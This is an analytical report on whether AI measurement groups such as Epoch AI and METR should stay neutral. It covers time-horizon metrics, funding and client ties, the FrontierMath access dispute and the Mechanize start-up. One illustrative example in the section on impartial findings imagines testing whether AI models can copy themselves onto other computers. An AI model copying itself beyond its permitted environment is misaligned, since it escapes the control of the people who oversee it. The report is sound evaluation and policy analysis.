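# Should organisations that measure AI progress take a stance on it?

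## Who measures AI progress, and what could neutrality mean for them?

An AI measurement organisation is a group whose main work is to measure, track or forecast what AI systems can do so that others can use the results. These groups include nonprofits, companies and government bodies. Their staff disagree about whether faster AI progress will be good for the world, and each organisation has to decide whether to take no position on this, state one or campaign for one.

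Two nonprofits come up most often in this argument. Epoch AI, based in San Francisco, grew out of a group of volunteers who began collecting data on machine-learning models in 2021. They founded the organisation in 2022, after the success of their paper on training compute (the amount of calculation used to make a model). Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI* lists databases of chips, data centres and investment, tests of new models, and forecasts of AI's effect on the economy. Its best-known product is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that OpenAI commissioned. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, explains in Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025) that donors pay for part of the work and clients, including Google and the British science ministry, pay for the rest. Epoch AI's *For press* describes the group to journalists as a "nonadvocacy" organisation.

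METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) tests AI agents, systems that carry out computer tasks by themselves, sometimes for hours. It began as ARC Evals, a team inside the Alignment Research Center, and became a separate nonprofit in 2023. By April 2026 it had about 30 staff. Its funding comes from donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models. It studies how dangerous AI systems are as well as how capable, and according to its mission statement, the purpose of the work is to avoid catastrophic mistakes.

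The field also includes the AI Futures Project, which works one floor above METR in Berkeley and writes forecasts, including the widely read 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. The company Artificial Analysis compares models, and the AI Index compiles data once a year. Academics and nonprofits write benchmarks, and governments have their own institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute. These groups rely on one another. METR now runs its tests on the UK institute's software (METR, 2026) and receives some of its funding from the institute. Epoch AI republishes METR's results in *METR Time Horizons*.

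### Benchmarks and time horizons

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that people use to score and compare AI models. Humanity's Last Exam, released in early 2025, is a set of difficult questions in subjects from chemistry to law. The best model at its release scored 13.4%, and by April 2026 the leading one scored 44.7%, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. On MMLU, an older exam of the same kind, leading models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, so close together that the differences could be noise. When this happens, researchers call the benchmark saturated and write a harder one, whose scores can't be directly compared with the old one's.

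The time horizon is METR's attempt to solve this problem. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on software tasks and then had AI models attempt the same tasks. The shortest tasks take a person seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. One 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, inferring the rules from examples. One eight-hour task is to make a tool that tests trading strategies run 30 times as fast. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, at which the model succeeds half the time.

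To find that length, the researchers fit a curve to each model's successes and failures. In a slightly rearranged form it is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Take an invented model with a horizon of two hours and $\beta = 1$. It has a 50% chance on a two-hour task, 80% on a half-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour task. Its 80% time horizon is therefore half an hour, a quarter of the headline figure. Real models show about the same gap: Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

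They also found that the 50% horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By April 2026 METR's measurements showed a doubling every three to four months, as Kevin Roose of the New York Times reported in an article that Malaysia's The Star reprinted as *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026).

The number is easy to misread. A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works, and agents usually finish much faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* points out that the horizon does not cover all two-hour jobs, because the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have answers that a program can mark. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems and concluded that the jump from 3 to 30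 minutes is much easier than the jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold.

Some critics go further. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR recruited its human testers largely through its staff's contacts and paid them by the hour, which rewards working slowly. METR also offered bonuses for speed, but Witkin thinks they were too uncertain to cancel this effect. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google and argues that AI handles far shorter tasks in real research work.

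The time horizon has also begun to reach its limits as a measure. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not give reliable values above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next round of measurements that November. The new tasks are longer and more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of them, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful.

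### Who uses the numbers

Investors and AI companies both use measurements of AI progress. Sequoia Capital's *2026: This is AGI* calls the performance of long-running agents the "one exponential curve to bet on". It cites METR for the trend and extrapolates it to 2037, when agents would complete tasks that would take a human expert a century. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 40 benchmarks into one score, to argue about the speed of progress, and wrote in *Import AI 458* that the graph gives him vertigo (Clark, 2026). The British science ministry has commissioned work from Epoch to inform its policy, and campaigners for regulation have cited METR's chart in calls for stronger safeguards.

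Sceptics draw the opposite conclusion from the same figures. When METR added a new high point to its chart in May 2026, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that success half the time is a low bar and that the chart covers only software (Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*). Roose found techno-optimists and people who fear catastrophe both citing METR's work. So these organisations have readers in every camp, and could lose some of them by taking a public stance. Their results also inform decisions that some of their own staff may think disastrous.

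### Five meanings of "neutral"

People who call a measurement organisation neutral may mean any of five things, and a group can have one without the others.

*Neutrality on progress* means taking no position on whether advancing AI is good for the world. *Policy neutrality* means recommending no laws or policies. An institute that has no view on AI progress but urges parliament to make companies publish their test results would be neutral on progress but not on policy. If a group's founders wrote that AI will cure diseases and cannot come too soon, but refused to comment on any bill, the group would be neutral only on policy.

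*Impartial findings* are results that an organisation would have reported in the same way whichever side they helped. Suppose a group that wants AI development to slow down tests whether models can copy themselves onto other computers. It expects them to succeed, but they fail. If the group publishes the failure as prominently as it would have published a success, its findings are impartial, even though they weaken its case and the group is not neutral on progress. A laboratory with no declared opinions could still fail to be impartial, for example by withholding an awkward result until after a client's product launch.

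In 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which software developers believed that AI tools made them about 20% faster, when the tools actually made them 19% slower. METR published the result even though it fit poorly with its own chart of fast progress, and people who thought AI was overhyped seized on it. A follow-up in 2026 estimated a speed-up of about 20%. One such episode is decent evidence of impartiality but not proof, because impartiality depends on what an organisation *would* have done with the opposite result, and outsiders never see that. They can, however, check whether the organisation keeps to a rule. METR's rule for time horizons is to publish once a model is public and METR has an estimate it can stand behind.

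Work has a *neutral effect* if it neither speeds up nor slows down AI development, whatever the opinions of the people who do it. For example, a team might publish a careful chemistry benchmark without comment, and companies might then train their models to do well on it. The findings would be impartial, but the benchmark would have sped up development. Sevilla writes that many of Epoch's projects may help to advance AI, and that Epoch will continue them as long as their main purpose is public understanding.

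*Independence* is freedom from control by an assessment's funders, suppliers or subjects. An organisation can take a stance and still be highly independent, as a campaign for a slowdown is when small donations fund it. A testing laboratory owned by an AI company is not independent, even if it has no opinions. Independence is also a matter of degree. METR's refusal of company money removes one means of control, but a company that gives it free access to models could presumably withdraw that access.

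A reader who only wants to know whether to believe a number needs impartial findings, and an organisation's independence is a good reason to expect them. The added benefit of neutrality on AI progress is less clear. It might make slanted results less likely, or it might only make readers more willing to listen, and each claim needs its own evidence.

### Pielke's four roles for experts

Scientists in other fields had this argument long before AI researchers did. In his book *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. named four roles that scientists can take. The opening chapter, *Four idealized roles of science in policy and politics*, begins with a visitor who asks a local where to eat. A local acting as a *pure scientist* only hands over the government's dietary guidelines. The Working Waterfront, a newspaper that covered a talk by Pielke, reports the other answers.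 The *science arbiter* names three or four places that serve lobster on the water, the *issue advocate* sends the visitor to McDonald's, perhaps because a nephew works there, and the *honest broker of policy alternatives* gives the visitor a list to choose from.

Two questions lie behind the four roles. One is what part science plays in society. The other is how democracy works, and a review in American Scientist explains Pielke's two answers to it: either experts join the contest of interests like any other advocates, or they clarify the choices for those who decide. Pielke, in *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, says that a healthy system needs all four roles. He does warn against a fifth, the stealth issue advocate, who pushes for an outcome while posing as a pure scientist or an arbiter. He has accused the United Nations' climate panel of exactly this, according to a review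 of the book, Issues in Science and Technology's *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?*

Epoch AI appears to claim the arbiter's role, since it supplies facts and declines to recommend laws. It moves closer to honest broking when it offers to work out how many developers a proposed rule would cover and what change would keep that number small. METR looks like an arbiter when it assesses a company's models. It has also given developers a new option by prototyping a way to tie their planned safeguards to their models' measured capabilities through conditional commitments, which are promises to add safeguards or stop if a model reaches a stated capability. Many developers have since adopted policies built on the idea. Government institutes are the clearest arbiters, because they serve officials who have decisions to make. Academic benchmark makers perhaps come nearest to pure science,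 though a test on which companies compete has practical consequences. Campaign groups are openly issue advocates. Forecasters are hard to place, since a scenario can show readers more courses of action or press for one.

Epoch and METR differ from an arbiter in one respect. The Swiss site naturalsciences.ch defines an arbiter as someone who answers factual questions that the decision-maker thinks relevant, whereas Epoch and METR choose many of their own questions and publish the answers to everybody. Pielke warns that experts who say they only want to improve public debate are likely to end up as stealth advocates unless they think more about their role. Epoch's hope for a smarter conversation about AI is close to that aim. This does not make Epoch a stealth advocate, but wanting to improve public debate is not enough to settle which role it plays.

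### The dispute

One side argues that taking a stance undermines the evidence. Once a group campaigns, its opponents can dismiss its numbers as advocacy, and its own staff may start to slant them. Pielke (2007), in the closing chapter of *The Honest Broker*, argues that issue advocacy threatens the other roles, and the honest broker's most of all. But he supports this side only in part, because he calls open advocacy noble and condemns only hidden advocacy.

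Others argue that staying silent about danger is itself a choice. The Breakthrough Institute's *What Role for Experts in the Climate Debate?* asks whether climate scientists who believe that inaction endangers society must promote the policies that seem to follow from their findings, even if doing so weakens their authority. In the case of AI, *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* (2026), an essay by someone who wrote one of METR's test tasks, argues that the time-horizon chart has helped investors and AI companies more than the public. The essayist is "less proud" of having contributed and wants evaluators to try to change the course of AI development as well as measure it. The evidence is a handful of prominent citations, which the essayist admits is a biased and incomplete sample.

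A third side thinks that stating views is more honest than claiming neutrality. *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?*, from 4S, a society for the social study of science, uses the political scientist Charles Lindblom's idea of the "thoughtful partisan". On this view, all analysis serves some interests and not others, so analysts should admit whose side they are on and then do careful work that helps people solve problems together, without narrowing the choice to one answer. This side and the first disagree partly about a factual question: how much readers discount a careful result when they learn what its authors want, and whether they discount it more when they discover a view that the authors had kept quiet.

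## How does Epoch AI define and defend its neutrality?

Epoch AI's staff disagree about whether advancing AI will be good for the world, and the organisation takes neither side. In *Funders*, its web page about funding and partnerships, Epoch calls itself "decidedly neutral on this question". That passage comes almost word for word from Sevilla's essay *What is Epoch?*. Epoch also says that it does not lobby or make policy recommendations.

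Epoch AI claims neutrality on both progress and policy, and Sevilla also promises impartial findings. Epoch says the main purpose of its work is public understanding, but does not claim that the work's effect is neutral. It says that some of its projects slow AI development, but its only examples are of work that may speed it up: the FrontierMath benchmark, studies of what could stop AI companies from building ever larger models, and research on scaling laws, the formulas that predict how much a model improves with more computing power.

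Outsiders can't easily check a project's main purpose, because only the people who chose it know which aim came first.

Epoch AI's neutrality applies to the organisation but not to its staff, whom it encourages to give their personal opinions. Some have left to act on those opinions. Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder, started Apollo Research, which works on AI safety. Another co-founder, Tamay Besiroglu, left with three colleagues to start Mechanize, which aims to help AI automate human work. Sevilla considers it natural for staff to leave for such different work.

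### Consequences without recommendations

Epoch will point out the consequences of a policy but won't recommend one. Its example is a compute threshold, a rule that applies to every model whose training took more than a set amount of calculation. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, treats a model as a possible "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP (floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic). Epoch is willing to say that keeping the number of affected developers small requires raising the threshold.

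Six days before Sevilla's essay came out, Epoch published a real forecast of this kind, though it counted models rather than developers. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) first projects the size of the largest training run in each future year from hardware spending, performance per dollar and the length of the run. It then assumes that other models will fall below the largest one in roughly the same pattern as in the past, and counts how many will pass each threshold. If trends continued, about 30 notable models would have passed $10^{26}$ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The 2030 figure would be 61 if investment stalled and 528 in a boom. To check these scenarios, the researchers asked 13 Epoch staff for forecasts, so the numbers depend partly on staff judgement.

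Epoch AI concluded that any regulation of this type would have to either cover a large number of models or raise its threshold over time. People with opposite aims can use this conclusion. A legislator who wants to regulate only a few giant developers would have to let the threshold rise, while one who wants to cover every powerful model would have to give the regulator more staff. Epoch would be making a recommendation only if it said which legislator was right.

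The distinction is real, but a report can respect it and still push readers one way. Epoch also wrote that the growing count could make $10^{26}$ FLOP difficult to use as a regulatory threshold after a few years, which is close to an argument against leaving it fixed. A supporter of a fixed threshold would also want to know how dangerous a model of that size will be in 2030, which a count of models doesn't measure. Open data partly remedies this, because other researchers can use it to study their own questions. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), for example, uses Epoch's database of notable models as the main source for a separate forecast to 2028.

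### The argument for neutrality

One reason for Epoch's neutrality is that its staff disagree, so it has no shared view to announce. This explains its silence on AI progress better than its silence on policy, because people who disagree about whether AI will turn out well could still agree that companies should publish their safety tests.

Epoch's main argument is that neutrality makes it more useful. Sevilla does not set this out step by step, but his essay implies three premises:

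1. People who know more about AI make better decisions about it, on average.
2. Most people who have to make such decisions see AI's development late and only in part.
3. Fewer of them would believe a group that had an agenda.

If all three are true, a group that supplies good data without sharing its opinions will improve more decisions than one that campaigns. Epoch AI states the first two openly, and Sevilla implies the third by describing Epoch's "unique service" as informing everyone without pushing one agenda.

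Sevilla says he believes that better-informed people make better decisions, though he adds that he won't agree with every decision that Epoch's work informs. One reader of the essay replied that three members of Epoch's staff, who should know far more about AI than the average reader, had recently made an incredibly bad decision, presumably a reference to their leaving for Mechanize. The objection also applies more generally, since Epoch's staff all have access to the same databases and still disagree about what should happen.

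This shows that information doesn't settle what people want, or how they weigh a cure for a disease against a small chance of catastrophe. But it doesn't refute the premise, which compares the same people with and without the information. Suppose a minister wants a law to cover about five AI models and doesn't realise that her draft would cover 200. Learning the correct number would improve her decision about the draft whatever she thinks of AI, but it would help her much less in deciding whether AI development should go ahead at all.

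A more serious problem is that some people can do much more with information than others. An investment fund can act on a forecast of data-centre construction within days, while a parliament may need years and most citizens can do very little. The forecast might help each of them make a better decision by their own standards. But if the fund's decision speeds up something harmful before parliament can respond, the public is worse off than if nobody had seen the forecast.

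There is some evidence on both sides. In its impact report for 2025, Epoch AI (2026) quotes Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who says the company uses a method from a joint project with Epoch to understand its unreleased models' capabilities. It also quotes Philip Fox of the KIRA Center, who used Epoch's data on computing clusters in a report on German AI strategy that informed talks with senior policymakers. AI companies already know much of this material, so publishing it probably informs outsiders more. The premise is plausible for single decisions, but whether it holds for their combined result depends on who can act fastest, which Sevilla's essay doesn't discuss.

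**How much can outsiders see?** Epoch AI's difficulty collecting data is good evidence for the second premise. It recorded 70 notable base models for 2023 but had a known training compute figure for only 44 of them. Unannounced models never enter its database, and the rest enter after a delay. When Epoch AI searched for models above $10^{25}$ FLOP, several developers had published too little for a direct estimate.

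The same evidence shows that Epoch is an outsider too. It can sometimes collect data without the companies' help, for example by using satellite images and building permits to track data centres, but for much else it relies on what developers choose to publish. Epoch could learn more by testing models before their release, and was considering this in 2025. But Sevilla worried that companies would require confidentiality agreements, which would stop Epoch from sharing what it learned.

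Epoch has less evidence that fewer people would believe a group with an agenda. Its impact report quotes Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI, who calls Epoch "highly trusted by all camps", at least in federal policy circles in Washington. Epoch chose this quotation from a survey of people who benefit from its work, so it reveals little about people who distrust the group. The range of sources that cite Epoch is better evidence. They include a Federal Reserve research note, the International Energy Agency and the scenario *AI 2027*, whose writers have little in common except that they need numbers.

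Even so, these people may trust Epoch because its data is free and well documented, and they might keep using it if Epoch took a stance. METR openly worries about catastrophe and still has readers on all sides of the debate, though it might have had more if it had said nothing.

### From "AI strategy" to "nonadvocacy"

Epoch described itself differently when it launched in 2022. Its founders said that it would improve forecasts of transformative AI, meaning systems that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did, and help grantmakers, policymakers and technical researchers make strategic decisions about AI. They also named the foundation Open Philanthropy as a close collaborator. Open Philanthropy's *Epoch — General Support (2022)* lists a first grant of $1.96 million under the foundation's programme on "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence".

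In its early days, Epoch sometimes withheld information. In the discussion after the announcement, a team member recalled at least three times when Epoch had dropped a project or cut something from an article, for reasons such as not wanting to draw attention to a topic. The same person thought that people worried about AI safety had become too secretive and should discuss these subjects more openly.

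Epoch AI publishes its research by default and says it studies facts "without an agenda". It wants to be useful to everyone "from governments to entrepreneurs". Its mission statement no longer mentions transformative AI. For journalists, Epoch AI has the label "nonadvocacy".

The founders' announcement called for no law and no slowdown, so Epoch did not move from campaigning to neutrality. Its intended audience has widened from people planning for transformative AI to everyone with a stake in the technology. Epoch has also publicly promised to be neutral, and critics can hold it to that promise. Much of its research is the same, including its databases of models and its forecasts from trends in computing power. Its main funder is still Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving.

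### The rules for paying clients

Epoch carried out 13 commissioned projects and consultations in 2025. Before it accepts a client, it asks whether it will have "full editorial independence over publishable outputs". This question is not on the list in Sevilla's essay, so Epoch seems to have added it since June 2025. Editorial independence prevents clients from vetoing Epoch's conclusions, but they can still choose the subject.

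Google DeepMind paid Epoch AI to study whether AI could keep growing at its current pace until 2030. In the resulting report, *AI in 2030*, Epoch found that the potential bottlenecks were probably surmountable, which is a convenient answer for a company spending heavily on growth. Epoch also assumes continued growth in its report on compute thresholds, so it may well have reached the same answer without DeepMind's funding. But the funding influenced which question Epoch's researchers worked on.

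Epoch AI prefers projects whose results it can publish, so that people other than the client can use and check them. It makes exceptions, for instance when it advises governments on sensitive topics. For the British research agency ARIA and the foundation Sentinel Bio, it wrote short private reports but published the data behind them.

Epoch also tries to charge at least as much as commercial consultants. Otherwise it would be subsidising its clients, some of which are among the richest companies in the world. The profits pay for public research, but they also give Epoch a reason to keep its clients happy.

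Finally, Epoch promises to disclose who sponsors its research and any agreement that gives a company access to its data. In the essay, Epoch acknowledges a past failure to be open about funding, when it told FrontierMath contributors about OpenAI's funding only if they asked. Its funding page now lists clients and the years they hired Epoch, but not the sums, and it may omit engagements worth less than $30,000. Readers can see from the page where a client might have influenced Epoch's work, but they can't tell whether it did.

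### Clients and shares

Epoch's clients include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, and the investment firms Bridgewater Associates and Sequoia Capital. Some of the AI companies have paid Epoch to assess their own products. For example, xAI commissioned a study of Grok 4's mathematical ability, and Google DeepMind commissioned one of Gemini Deep Think's. A company that dislikes such a study can hire someone else next time.

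Client income seems to be a small part of Epoch AI's budget. Epoch raised $10.3 million from donors and collaborators in 2025, and its listed donations for that year total just under $10 million. The remaining $0.3 million or so would have to include all the client work, a Schmidt Sciences grant of undisclosed size and every small gift. That looks too low for 13 projects at consultants' prices, so the two figures may count multi-year grants differently. Still, Epoch says most of its funding comes from grants and donations, so it could probably afford to lose any one client.

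Epoch AI has another financial interest because it puts part of its funds into AI and semiconductor shares, within a diversified portfolio. It reasons that these shares will rise if AI becomes more important, so it will have more money when its work matters most. This is a sensible hedge, but it also means that Epoch, which takes no position on AI progress, makes money when investors expect more of it. Investors also use the data Epoch publishes on chip sales and data centres. Epoch does not disclose the size of its holdings on its funding page, so readers can't judge how strong the incentive is.

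### One dominant donor

Coefficient Giving matters far more to Epoch's finances than any client. By November 2026, Epoch's funding page listed donations with stated amounts totalling $50.06 million since 2022. Coefficient Giving gave $47.85 million of this (95.6%), and seven other donors gave the remaining $2.21 million. These totals leave out client income, the Schmidt Sciences grant and donations below $70,000. Nearly half of Coefficient Giving's total came from a single $22.7 million grant in October 2026, which was more than four times what Epoch spent in 2025.

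The donor is not neutral about the risks of AI. Its chair, Cari Tuna, says in Forbes India's *Change agents* that competition is pushing the technology forward as fast as possible and that society may struggle to keep up. She thinks managing the risks will take coordination between companies and between countries. In May 2026 the foundation published Rosenfeld (2026), *A Personal Letter from George Rosenfeld on Transformative AI*, in which one of its deputy directors explains why the current trajectory worries him. The foundation also increased its spending on AI safety and security from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and in Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* it expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026.

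This doesn't make Coefficient Giving an opponent of AI. Tuna compares AI to nuclear power. She thinks early accidents and the regulation that followed held nuclear power back for decades, and that more thoughtful rules at the start could have prevented the accidents and left more room for innovation. But she and her husband, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, do try to influence AI companies and governments. Forbes India reports that their grants support policy advocacy and even lobbying, which Epoch rules out for itself.

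The couple also have a financial link to the industry. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021. In 2025 the couple moved the stake into a non-profit vehicle, so that any large return would go to philanthropy and nobody would suspect a conflict of interest. By late that year it was worth an estimated $500 million. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that such links will grow. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, projects that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Money for independent scrutiny of AI companies would then depend on how highly investors value those companies. So far, however, the couple's giving has come largely from Moskovitz's own fortune.

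A donor this large could influence Epoch without asking for a particular result. More than 90% of Coefficient Giving's money came as general support, which leaves Epoch free to choose its projects. But Epoch spent $5 million in 2025, and the seven other donors have together given less than half that amount since 2022. Epoch's staff know they need to keep Coefficient Giving's confidence. Epoch also has a personal connection to the donor through Tom Davidson, who sat on its four-person board in January 2026 and worked at Open Philanthropy when he advised Epoch in 2022.

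But the donor, Coefficient Giving, has a good reason to want accurate numbers. Luke Muehlhauser, who manages its grants on AI governance, says his team often uses figures from Epoch's reports to estimate how soon advanced AI will arrive. If Epoch slanted those figures to please the foundation, it would mislead the foundation about where to spend its money.

Evidence of rapid AI progress benefits Epoch's clients, a donor worried about AI and Epoch itself. It attracts investors to AI companies, raises the value of Epoch's shares and makes a safety funder's work look more urgent. The donor's interests may balance the commercial ones on some other questions, such as how well a proposed safeguard would work. But Epoch seems to have the least incentive to report evidence that AI progress is slowing down, so its handling of such evidence would be the best test of its impartiality.

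## Did an OpenAI-funded benchmark and the Mechanize start-up undermine Epoch's neutrality?

Epoch AI came under public attack twice in the first half of 2025. In January, critics pointed out that OpenAI had paid for the FrontierMath benchmark and could see most of its problems and answers. In April, one of Epoch's founders launched a company that aims to automate all work, and took several colleagues with him.

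### Who paid for FrontierMath, and who knew

The investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot of FrontierMath. Epoch then approached several possible funders for the full benchmark, and OpenAI agreed to provide money and technical help. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* gives the terms. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It has the questions and solutions, except for a holdout set of 50 problems, for which it gets only the questions. The holdout set lets Epoch test models on problems whose solutions no AI company has seen. Epoch can test any company's model on FrontierMath and publish the score, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

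More than 60 mathematicians helped write the problems. They signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch told them not to email about the problems or type them into online editors. The secrecy mattered because once a model has trained on a test's questions, its score no longer shows how well it would do on new ones. But according to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post by one of Epoch's contractors, most of the people involved believed that only Epoch would hold the problems and run the tests.

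Epoch announced the benchmark on 7 November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI. On 20 December OpenAI presented a new model, o3, and reported that it had solved 25.2% of the problems. The previous best score was 2.0%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. About seven hours before the presentation, Epoch had added a sentence to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support. It did not mention that OpenAI owned the problems or could see the solutions, and Epoch still did not write to the contractors.

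The contractor's post brought this to wide attention in January 2025. TechCrunch's *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025) reported that Carina Hong had heard from six mathematicians who contributed to the benchmark. None had known that OpenAI would have exclusive access, and most were unsure they would have taken part if they had. Six people who spoke to a critic may not be typical of the more than 60 contributors, but the missing information mattered to some of them. Another critic pointed out that many people will work for less when they think they are helping a nonprofit.

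Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, apologised. He said that OpenAI's contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding earlier (Fortune, 2025). Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly. It asked before the November announcement but received permission only shortly before the o3 presentation. Epoch later acknowledged, however, that the contract had not stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was funding the benchmark.

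Epoch's accounts differ on how much it told the mathematicians. Besiroglu wrote that Epoch had told some of them about funding from an AI lab, though not systematically and without naming the lab. In June, Sevilla wrote that it had told those who asked. On either account, a mathematician who didn't ask could easily have finished the work without learning who the customer was.

### Could anyone trust the o3 score?

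OpenAI had run the test itself, and when it announced its record, Epoch was still developing the holdout set, the main safeguard against an inflated score. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote that he personally thought the score was genuine, but that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested o3 on the holdout set. Besiroglu had said the set already "enables us to independently verify" what models can do.

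OpenAI also promised Epoch that it would not train models on the problems, but the agreement was only verbal. Several readers urged Epoch to get it in writing. One of the mathematicians replied that a written promise would hardly be more reassuring, since nobody outside OpenAI could check whether the company had kept it.

A promise not to train on the problems also leaves other uses open. *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* gives the example of a process reward model, a program that grades the steps in another model's reasoning. OpenAI could use FrontierMath to check whether such a program worked well, then use the program in training. It could also try several training methods on small models and keep the one that scored best. Both uses would give OpenAI an advantage over companies without access to the problems, even though no FrontierMath problem would enter the training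 data.

Nat McAleese of OpenAI said that the company had not used any FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3 or its predecessor o1. The timing makes this plausible, because work on the problems seems to have begun only around September 2024, about three months before OpenAI presented o3. This reasoning doesn't apply to later models, which OpenAI developed when it already had the problems.

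### New rules and a corrected benchmark

In June 2025 Sevilla conceded that OpenAI's exclusive access had reduced confidence in the FrontierMath results of OpenAI's models. Epoch AI committed to keeping ownership of its future benchmarks and giving AI companies equal access, by either publishing each benchmark or letting any company use it under controlled conditions for a fee. It also promised to tell all contributors about the funding without being asked, and not to release a benchmark without naming its funders.

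These rules did not undo the existing deal. By January 2025 OpenAI had commissioned a harder set of problems, Tier 4, and Sevilla said that no other AI company would have access to that set either. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* discloses that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch therefore applied its disclosure rule to Tier 4 but not its rules on ownership and equal access.

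On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems, and that most of the flags were probably right. Epoch released a second version a month later. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, it had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

Epoch AI lists a "FrontierMath Data Audit" among its 2026 projects with OpenAI, presumably this review. If so, OpenAI helped correct a test on which its own models compete. When an answer key is wrong, a model that finds the right answer gets no credit, so corrections probably help the strongest models most. OpenAI could also spot such errors more easily than its rivals, because it could compare its models' answers with the key.

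This time, however, Epoch disclosed OpenAI's role, published how many problems it had corrected and removed, and kept the old version available for comparison. Announcing that more than two-fifths of its best-known product needed repair can't have helped Epoch's business, so the announcement is some evidence that it reports unwelcome results. Money for repairs has also come from Coefficient Giving, which gave $70,000 for improvements to FrontierMath in March 2025.

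A newer benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, avoids the worst of the access problem because nobody has solutions that a funder could see early. It consists of questions that mathematicians have seriously tried and failed to answer, and Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that a problem qualifies only if a computer can check a proposed solution. Epoch's client list for 2026 does include work for OpenAI on a verifier for the benchmark. Knowing exactly how the verifier checks an answer could give OpenAI a small advantage, but a much smaller one than having the answer.

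The FrontierMath deal breached only one of the five meanings of neutrality, independence. OpenAI controlled when the public learned who had paid, and it still controls whether its competitors can see the problems. The money may also have mattered a great deal to Epoch. One reader used Epoch's job advertisements to estimate a total cost of $400,000 to $2 million. He assumed about 1,000 problems, far more than OpenAI commissioned, so the true figure could be lower. For comparison, Coefficient Giving's main grant to Epoch in 2024 was $4.1 million.

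The episode gives less reason to doubt Epoch's findings. The disputed o3 score was OpenAI's own, and Glazer publicly declined to confirm it on Epoch's behalf. No critic showed that Epoch had altered a result to please OpenAI. The deal also did not test Epoch's neutrality on AI progress or policy, since a group can build a benchmark for an AI company without having a view on whether AI is good or which laws it needs. Some critics objected mainly that FrontierMath would speed up AI development, but Epoch has never promised that its work has a neutral effect.

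Epoch's most serious failure was letting people work on a project without telling them who would own the result. This doesn't fit any of the five meanings of neutrality, and neutrality would not have prevented it. A group that campaigned openly for or against AI could have done the same thing.

### The launch of Mechanize

Besiroglu launched Mechanize on 17 April 2025 with Ege Erdil, another Epoch researcher, and Matthew Barnett, who had already left Epoch. In June, Sevilla said that Besiroglu and three other employees had left for the company. Mechanize builds simulated workplaces, tests and training data so that AI agents can learn office jobs by practising them. Its stated aim is to achieve "the full automation of the economy" as soon as possible. To show how much this could be worth, the founders noted that workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year. According to Website Planet,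 the company's backers include Nat Friedman, who had also paid for the FrontierMath pilot, and Jeff Dean of Google.

The launch of Mechanize drew fierce criticism. *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) reports that Holly Elmore, the director of PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt advanced AI development, called Besiroglu a traitor. Another critic on X called the launch "approximate confirmation" that Epoch's research had been feeding directly into work on the most advanced AI. One of Epoch's own directors posted, "Yay just what I wanted for my bday: a comms crisis", according to TechCrunch's *Famed AI researcher launches controversial startup to replace all human workers everywhere* (2025).

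Besiroglu defended automation by arguing that it could raise wages in the jobs AI can't do, and that even if wages fell, people would still have income from rents, dividends and government welfare. This may reassure people who own shares or live in a country with generous benefits, but it is less reassuring for those who live on their wages alone, unless governments or companies share the gains.

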